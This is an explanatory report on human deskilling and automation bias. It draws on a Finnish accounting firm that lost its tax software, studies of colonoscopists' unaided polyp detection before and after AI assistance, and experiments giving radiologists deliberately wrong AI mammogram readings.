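Several people at AccComp described how trust led to less checking, and less checking to less understanding. There is less evidence for the last link, from lost skill to greater dependence. FAMSyst did nearly the whole job from the beginning, so the accountants had little more to hand over. They also did not feel the job getting harder until the program was withdrawn, when they pleaded with managers to build the automatic functions into the new system. The case is therefore better evidence of a steady decline than of a cycle that speeds itself up.

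### Why nobody noticed

Before FAMSyst, the tax authorities regularly wrote to the accountants about errors and unclear entries. The program eliminated most of these problems, and the letters nearly stopped. When the tax office did write, the accountants could copy the answer FAMSyst had prepared. Questions from this independent source might have revealed how little the accountants understood, but they no longer had to work out the answers themselves.

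Sue said there had been no danger because the program worked. John said that nobody at the time had recognised that staff could lose skills. However, in the 2023 paper, the researchers coded the interviews as including a case where someone raised this possibility and nobody acted on it. AccComp also had an expert and a training programme, which may have made the problem look solved. The managers who decided to withdraw FAMSyst did not realise how much their staff relied on it.

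FAMSyst made almost no mistakes, so the accountants probably let few of its errors through. The errors after the withdrawal were their own. The case shows that the accountants would have been poorly placed to notice a mistake if FAMSyst had made one, whereas the editor approved a machine's bad output in the mistranslated contract. John similarly said that someone who has lost the know-how won't be alarmed by a wrong number.

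### What one case can show

Penttinen and his co-authors were studying automation in general when they came across skill loss. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at AccComp, and three accountants said they were struggling without FAMSyst. By September 2020 the researchers had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the program's maker and one from the national association of accounting firms. In the second round they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee brought it up, so as not to suggest the answer.

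Only four of the 16 described losing skill themselves, and they did so from memory, after a crisis. Nobody had tested them before, during or after their years with FAMSyst. They also disliked the withdrawal, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work had become. Some of the trouble would have followed any sudden move from a good program to spreadsheets, even if nobody had forgotten anything. The missing allocations are the best evidence, because they led to complaints from clients and a bill from consultants, which are harder to misremember than how well one used to understand something.

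The researchers later showed their model to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing and said their colleagues had already discussed the problem. This suggests that others in the trade recognise the pattern, but four people's agreement is weak evidence that the causes in the model are right.

This single case shows that a firm can lose an ability it is legally responsible for without any sign of the loss in the finished work, but not how often this happens. Firms seldom let researchers study such failures, and AccComp attracted attention because something had gone wrong. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite earlier studies in which long-term users of decision aids for auditors knew less about their field, but also a study of company-wide business software that found no deskilling. They suggest comparing similar firms that used the same program, some of which kept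 it and some of which dropped it, to help separate the effect of the program from the effect of losing it.

The case also leaves open whether AccComp's mistake was losing the skill or withdrawing the program. Nothing seems to have gone wrong while FAMSyst was running. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard. Letting the skill go while keeping the software would be close to the reasoning in Gan and Gan's simulation, where an organisation with an excellent checker stops paying for practice. But the simulated organisation foresaw the loss and accepted it, whereas AccComp never made that choice and withdrew the program without knowing what it would have to replace.

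### What carries over to AI tools

An AI system that is usually right and produces finished-looking work gives people the same reasons to stop checking that the accountants had, and they can also lose it suddenly. In an interview for Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI…*, Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenAI forcing users to move from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5. A prompt that had worked for a long time may stop working after such a change. AccComp chose the date of the withdrawal, but an AI company's customers may not be able to choose when a model is replaced.

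Other parts of the case apply less well to AI. FAMSyst applied known rules, gave the same answer each time and could show its steps. AI models can invent facts, and *The AI paradox*, Jędrzejka's paper on AI in accounting, identifies their lack of transparency as one of the profession's main long-term problems. Careless checking is likely to do more harm with AI than it did at AccComp, because there are more errors to miss. The extra errors could also make the loss of skill easier to notice, since people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep checking. The most dangerous system may be one that still makes serious mistakes but is reliable enough that people check it less carefully.

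Recovering from the loss of an AI tool might also be harder. The accountants could reconstruct FAMSyst's method from old spreadsheets because the program followed definite rules, and its maker still employed people who understood them. An AI model has no such list of rules. A firm that lost one AI tool could probably switch to a competitor's, though, and ask it to explain the tax rules. The firm could then produce its reports, but its staff would still have to judge whether the explanation was right.

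AI also covers far more kinds of work than FAMSyst, which took over one specialised job. FAMSyst's users remained competent accountants in other areas, which must have helped them relearn that job. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that generative AI is the first technology to automate the thinking and interpretation long considered uniquely human.

Some in the accounting profession hope that staff can supervise AI by learning the principles behind a procedure they never carry out, and the Journal of Accountancy's *How will accountants learn new skills when AI does the work* (2026) describes training of this kind. AccComp's experience gives some reason for doubt. Its accountants had manuals, explanations and training sessions, but Amy recalled tuning out because the program already had the answers. Training might work better if people had to use what they learned. Ruissalo suggests workshops on unusual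 cases, practice without automation, and regular audits in which staff have to justify a result. A firm could also work without the tool on some days while keeping it as a backup, much like the arrangement that let researchers measure Polish doctors' performance with and without AI.

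## Colonoscopy with and without AI assistance

Four Polish clinics that began using AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 had records from before then, whereas nobody had measured the accountants' skills before AccComp withdrew its software. The clinics were also in a trial that switched the AI off on some days, so researchers could compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after they started using it.

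### What the doctor does and what the AI adds

Many bowel cancers begin as adenomas, growths on the wall of the colon that are not yet cancerous. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip to the far end of the colon, then slowly pulls it back while watching the wall on a screen. The doctor looks for polyps (growths of any kind) and can usually remove them during the procedure. A laboratory then determines which were adenomas.

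Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, cite estimates that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas and 9% of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. Some missed adenomas are hidden behind folds of the bowel, while others appear on the screen but the doctor does not recognise them.

AI detection software analyses the colonoscopy video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It can only mark what the camera shows, and the doctor steers the camera. The doctor also decides whether each box marks a real polyp and has to notice any that the software misses. A doctor who had lost the ability to find polyps alone would miss those as well.

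Clinics judge colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, but the rate is useful because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average.

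### The fall in four Polish clinics

The Polish clinics installed their AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for ACCEPT, a trial of whether AI improves cancer screening. The system then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, including for patients who came for ordinary diagnostic examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations of these diagnostic patients from about three months before the AI arrived and about three months after. It leaves out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the new system so that doctors had time to get used to it.

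Nineteen doctors carried out the examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true falls that would fit the data, ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before. Most of the doctors did worse, and only four did better.

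The AI did not make up for the loss. The doctors' detection rate with the AI on was 3 percentage points below their unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance.

### Why only a trial could show it

A colon with a missed adenoma looks healthy to the doctor who missed it, so no single examination could have alerted anyone. The doctors also could not have seen the fall in their own detection rates, because each did on average only about 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second. Even in 100 examinations, a doctor whose true rate was 28% would find adenomas in about 28 patients, give or take four or five by chance, so a drop to 22 would not stand out.

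Pooling all 19 doctors' results solves that problem, but only if some examinations still take place without AI. If a clinic had used AI in every examination after installing it, its managers would have seen detection fall from 28.4% to 25.3%, and could have blamed the software, the patients or chance. A clinic that had no earlier records and compared AI days with other days would have seen 25.3% against 22.4% and concluded that the AI was helping. The Polish researchers had both the earlier records and the days without AI, so they could see that detection without AI had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%.

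### Other explanations for the fall

Other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods being compared. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed time to examine diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may not have changed much, since these patients replaced people who would have come for screening. But patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so nobody can check whether they hurried.

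The change in patients is a serious problem for the study. If the new patients lowered detection on all days and the AI gave its usual modest help, the figures would look much as they do even though no doctor had become worse.

Budzyń and colleagues reply that the change in patients should have raised detection, because the second period included more men and more sedated patients. Men do have more adenomas, but sedation made no clear difference in the study's own data. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those two groups. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

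The fall was uneven across clinics. One began with a rate of 39.7%, far above the others, and dropped by 12 points. Without that clinic, the overall fall shrinks from 6 points to about 4.5 and is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the clinics with the highest starting rates. A clinic with an unusually good three months has probably been lucky as well as skilled, and its next three months will tend to be closer to its usual rate. Regression to the mean explains the average fall less well. The researchers did not pick clinics for their high rates, so luck should have pushed some of the others up, but the rate fell at all four.

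The doctors also found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, and slightly more cancers (eight after, six before). The growths they missed were therefore probably small ones, which matter less to patients. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to rule out that their detection rate had risen or fallen by up to about half.

In a published reply to other doctors' letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described it as generating hypotheses rather than providing definitive conclusions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, similarly classes the finding as a "signal", his term for a result that rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

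### Norway: before, during and after

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were not. Together they examined 5,013 patients.

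The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it does not require waiting for a laboratory result, though it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last. Only the less experienced doctors improved, and their rate in the last phase, adjusted for differences between doctors, was almost the same as in the first. Neither group showed a significant loss.

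The result for the experienced doctors is more informative. They did more than 1,000 examinations in each phase, enough to detect a fall as large as the Polish one about nine times in ten, by a simple calculation that ignores differences between doctors. For the less experienced doctors, the chance was only about six in ten, because three of the seven did just 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Their last phase also came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

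A loss like the one in Poland might not appear even among the experienced doctors, for two reasons. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm would leave out most of the loss. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI less, since it didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues note that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and that false alarms could be tiring.

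Mori co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. He has also disclosed consultancy and speaker's fees from Olympus, which makes the AI system used in Poland. This is a reason for some caution about the explanation that reconciles his two studies, but he published a worrying result and then a reassuring one, so he does not appear committed to either conclusion.

### Japan: AI in half the rooms

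*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study of similar size, also found no loss. It covered a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, where doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of detection. Doctors who had high adenoma detection rates before the AI arrived became better at finding adenomas without it, while those with lower rates stayed about the same.

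Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, pointed out that the detailed figures oddly showed that doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI. Henry and East suggested that the boxes might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

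Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI, 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across. Growths of that size are hard to overlook with or without AI, so the team thought the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching had not captured. This explanation is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the study's main finding. If the patients examined without AI had more cancers, they may have had more adenomas too, which would make the doctors' unaided detection look better than it was.

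### Comparing the three studies

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced | One centre, no novices |
| When they worked unaided | On some days, using AI on others | After the AI had gone | In some rooms, using AI in others |
| Length of study | Six months | Three and a half years | Three years |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
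| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | Held steady or improved |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary, which would reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. Doctors who use AI on some days may search less carefully on the days without it, then recover once they stop using it entirely. The Japanese study makes this harder to believe, because its doctors also switched between AI and no AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. However, they could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and a trend that long might not show a short dip in the first months.

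The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than "a loss" and "no loss" suggest. A true drop of two to five points in experienced doctors' unaided detection would fit within both studies' margins of error, though the studies did not count quite the same thing.

Experienced doctors may find somewhat fewer small growths without AI during the months when they are getting used to it, but the evidence for this is one study whose result has another plausible explanation. There is fairly good evidence that using AI for roughly 100 to 300 examinations each, as the experienced Norwegian doctors did, does not cause a large and lasting loss of skill. Nobody has yet tested doctors who have used AI for nearly every examination over many years, and they are the ones most like AccComp's accountants.

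### Skill or attention

If the fall in Poland was real, lack of practice probably did not cause it. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and skills built up over 28 years do not usually fade after three months of reduced practice. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. This is closer to complacency than to deskilling, except that it continued when the doctors knew that no AI was checking alongside them. Attention should also recover faster than skill, which would fit the Norwegian result.

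An eye-tracking experiment offers some support. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the gaze of 21 people, about half of them novices, as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. Each person watched the videos once with the AI's boxes and once without, three weeks apart. Seventeen of the videos contained a polyp, and the others contained only false alarms.

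With the AI's boxes on screen, viewers' eyes travelled about 6.5% less distance, and about 11% less in the videos without polyps. Troya and colleagues suggest that viewers were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. The AI marked polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but viewers took about 2.9 seconds to respond with or without its help. They found 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but mistook normal tissue for a polyp in six videos with the AI and four without it, which is a mild form of doctors following wrong AI advice.

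This shows that people look differently while the AI is on, but not that they look less well after it has been switched off. Viewers who moved their eyes less may also have been looking more carefully. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, links finding adenomas to a slow gaze, because the eye has to rest on a small growth for about a tenth of a second to recognise it. The viewers were also watching a video, which is easier than steering a camera. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, a Dutch study from Radboud University Medical Center, tracked doctors' gaze in a more realistic setting, during real colonoscopies on 52 patients.

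In a letter to the journal with the same title as the Polish paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be harmless. If the AI reliably spots polyps, doctors might sensibly spend less effort on spotting them and more on showing the camera every part of the bowel wall. That could be true, but the Polish figures don't support it. If the Polish doctors had redirected their effort well, they should have found more adenomas with the AI on than they used to find alone, and they did not.

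The same letter recommends that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule some work with the AI off. This is what the Polish trial did by accident, but it takes a lot of patients. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations from before it introduced the AI and 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall. If the AI does help, some patients examined without it will also get a worse examination, which their doctors will have to justify.

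### Doctors who trained with AI

In the only direct comparison here, new doctors who had trained with AI found more growths on their own than those who had trained without it. One might expect the opposite, with new doctors harmed most, because they could fail to learn how to search at all. Orzeszko and colleagues, at a university in Kraków, studied six doctors who had just finished training, three with AI and three without, and counted what each found in their first 1,000 examinations working alone with no AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

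This evidence is weaker than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the study compares three doctors with three others, and trainees' detection rates commonly differ by far more than 5 points. Nobody assigned the six to their training at random, so the AI-trained group may have included better doctors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training with AI always prevents people from learning. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel slowly and in detail.

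In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, a report from Montreal, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) claim a similar benefit for a different task, identifying a polyp's type by eye. They compared 30 doctors' diagnoses of 2,855 polyps, made over more than four years, with the laboratory's. When the doctors had AI help, their odds of being right rose by 3.4% a month. Without it, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, which could be chance.

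The doctors' performance with AI assistance improved, perhaps because they learned when to trust the AI. Their unaided performance did not clearly improve, so despite the title, this is not evidence that they became more skilled. Unaided performance did not get worse either, so the report does not support the worry about deskilling.

### When the control group has already changed

If the Polish result is real, the trials that made AI look useful may have overstated its benefit. In a typical trial, the same doctors do some colonoscopies with AI and others without, and the researchers treat the ones without as normal care. But if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, those colonoscopies are worse than normal care, and the comparison favors AI.

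In the Polish data, the detection rate on days with AI was 3 percentage points higher than on other days, but 3 points lower than in the period before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may come from a similar decline in doctors' unaided performance in the control group. This is hard to check because most trials did not record how their doctors performed before they first used the system.

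One way around the problem is to use control doctors who never had the AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study that did this with more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Researchers compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had received AI devices with 97 that had not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell slightly from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The devices could not have changed the habits of doctors who did not have them, so this relative gain of about 5 points is better evidence that AI helps.

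This difference is smaller than the 8 points found in the randomised trials. Weakened control groups could explain some of the gap, but so could doctors not always using the devices they had, or the unusually high starting rate at these hospitals. The comparison also covers only work with the devices available, so doctors at the equipped hospitals could have become worse at searching without them while their detection rate still rose.

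The same problem can arise in any trial where people alternate between working with AI and without it. It will get harder to avoid, because once nearly every clinic has the software, researchers will struggle to find doctors who have never used it.

### How long a missed growth stays hidden

If a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient goes home with a clear result. The adenoma may never become cancerous, or another doctor may find and remove it at a later colonoscopy. Otherwise, the mistake comes to light when the patient is diagnosed with bowel cancer, and even then nobody could say whether a more careful search would have found the adenoma, or whether AI contributed to the miss.

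None of the studies of doctors' unaided detection followed patients long enough to measure this delay. Okumura and colleagues ran their study for three years, and they say that finding out whether AI prevents later cancers will take substantially longer and many more patients. The delay is therefore probably years, long enough for a doctor to carry out thousands more examinations before any result comes back. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

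Doctors therefore rely on the adenoma detection rate as an early warning, which AccComp's managers did not have. AI may be making this warning less reliable. Henry and East argue that the rate used to predict later cancers because it reflected how thoroughly a doctor inspected the whole bowel. AI raises it mostly by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, so a doctor using AI could score well while inspecting the bowel less thoroughly than before. If Henry and East are right, a clinic's detection rate could rise while its patients' risk of cancer stayed the same or increased.

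The drop in detection in Poland happened in the winter of 2021–22, but Budzyń and colleagues did not publish it until August 2025. The ACCEPT trial, which revealed the drop, should eventually show whether AI detection prevents cancers. It was still running in early 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

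## Radiologists given wrong AI readings

Researchers tested the pilots and the colonoscopists with the machine off, and the Finnish accountants learned what they could still do only after losing their program. But people mostly oversee a machine while it is on, when complacency or automation bias can lead even a skilled person to miss its errors. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people work unaided separately from how often they catch the machine's errors.

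To measure how often people catch an AI system's errors, researchers have to know which of its answers are wrong. Breast screening suits this because hospitals keep old mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and know which women turned out to have cancer. Researchers can show radiologists a mix of right and wrong AI readings and count how many of the wrong ones the radiologists correct.

### Wrong scores for twelve mammograms

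In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an early experiment of this kind, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. Low categories mean a benign result and high ones suggest cancer. The researchers chose a category to propose for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

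| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong.

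These percentages probably understate how often the radiologists noticed a problem, because a reader who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one was counted as incorrect. Every reading also came with AI advice, so the experiment does not show how well the same people would have read those 12 images without it. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists who meet many errors have more chances to become suspicious, but they may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, so it is hard to tell which way these conditions distort the result.

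In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues in Milan planted subtler errors in the output of a real AI system. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap highlighting the areas behind its score. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and in about 17% with them. The least experienced were the most easily misled.

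The heatmaps may have helped less than this suggests, because the radiologists used them in the last session, after they had already seen every image twice. In an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

An AI system can also fail by not marking a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, examined them again with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked.

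The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading alone, about 10 of the 14, but only 39%, or five to six, with the AI on. The readers had not forgotten how to recognise these cancers, since they had found most of them six weeks earlier. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that they had little experience of using AI, so long reliance on it can't explain the drop either. A test with the AI switched off, like the one Casner's pilots took, would not have revealed the problem.

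The false alarms had the opposite effect. The typical reader correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked when reading alone, but 39% with the AI's marks on screen. So readers can also do better with a wrong AI reading than without one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that may explain why. Six of the ten readers wrongly wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram alone. Only two did so when they could see the AI's reading, which marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers counted the marks as errors, but the low scores might well have reassured the readers.

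Both changes mean the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. If they had just followed the AI, they would have recalled more of the healthy women it marked. They may therefore have missed some of the cancers because they were generally reluctant to recall anyone when the AI's reading suggested little cause for concern.

The readers also searched differently when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. This difference is small beside the fall in detection, so it probably explains only part of the fall. Readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

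### Expecting help

The effect might begin before the software gives any advice. Older breast-screening software, called computer-aided detection, showed its marks only after the radiologist had searched the image unaided. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people search less thoroughly when they know they will get a second look with the marks. In the study, 52 people without medical expertise looked for clusters of tiny calcium specks in 100 artificial images, both with and without the software.

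When the volunteers expected marks, they looked at significantly less of each image before the marks appeared. However, they did not find significantly fewer of the targets that the software failed to mark, perhaps because they made up for the shorter first search when they searched again after the marks appeared. Radiologists with real patients could behave differently.

Searching less of an image can be sensible. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* covers an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Jessie Gommers, who led the study, thought they were setting priorities better. In an editorial covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the study used far more cancers than real screening would contain, and called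 for tests at realistic rates, such as cancer in about 0.4% of women. Taib's study also had a high rate, with cancers in 40 of its 60 cases. Readers in an ordinary clinic might pay even less attention to unmarked areas because they almost never find anything there, and airport screeners face the same problem.

### Wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check an area marked by an AI by looking at it again. When a doctor asks a large language model (a system such as ChatGPT that produces text) for a diagnosis, the answer is a fluent argument, and Sánchez suggests that checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch.

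*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned some of the doctors to receive advice with clinically significant errors inserted in three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that doctors who had taken it could still be misled. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of another remedy, a nudge meant to make doctors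 less inclined to accept wrong advice.

This effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. These experiments therefore partly measure ordinary deference to advice.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from AI. In a trial led by Goh, also covered in Sánchez's review, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not establish why access to the model helped so little, though the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions. A doctor who rejected all of the model's suggestions would catch every error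 but get no benefit from the model, so a catch rate means little unless researchers also record how often people accept correct advice.

### Does losing experience lower the catch rate?

In the 2023 experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as their skills changed, so the experiment does not show whether radiologists who lose skill by relying on AI will catch fewer errors.

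Very experienced radiologists differ from beginners in other ways too. They may have stayed in the job because they were good at it or liked it. They trained without AI and may feel freer to overrule it. A radiologist with 15 years of experience who has relied on AI for the last three also differs from a beginner, because she might retain most of what she knew or relearn it quickly. The very experienced group also had only five members.

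Experience also seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63.3% of readings either way. Taib's readers, who also had long experience, coped well with false alarms but badly with cancers that the AI had missed. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, drew the same contrast in an editorial on their results.

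This makes sense because an expert can examine a false mark, but she can find a missed cancer only by searching the rest of the image. If so, losing skill would mainly lead people to accept the AI's false findings, and losing attention would mainly lead them to overlook what it missed. This is a conjecture from a few small experiments. To test it, researchers would have to plant errors in the AI readings given to the same radiologists over several years, with one group using AI heavily and another not. None of these experiments did that, and the colonoscopy studies that followed doctors over time measured their detection without AI, not their ability to notice its errors.

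In the 2023 figures, the very experienced radiologists were less than 3 percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the AI's advice was right, but about 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. If an AI system were wrong in 1% of cases, the overall gap would still be under 3 points, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could hardly tell whether experts or beginners were checking the AI.

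### The Swedish screening trial

An AI system that is right often enough could improve the final result for patients even if radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes. The best evidence for this is the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to mammography screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the others.

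Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

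A hypothetical example shows why this does not contradict Taib's experiment. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10.

| | Of 90 cancers the AI marks | Of 10 cancers the AI misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 77 | 4 | 81 |

On cases the AI gets wrong, the radiologists' accuracy falls from 7 in 10 to 4 in 10, roughly the drop that Taib measured, yet screening still finds seven more cancers. A low rate of catching the AI's mistakes can therefore be acceptable. The trial's count of interval cancers strengthens this reply, because it includes cancers that a radiologist overlooked after a reassuring score.

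Other programmes have also detected more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of more than 460,000 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without it, and in Denmark the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI. Neither study assigned women at random, but together with MASAI they are strong evidence that AI now improves the results of breast screening.

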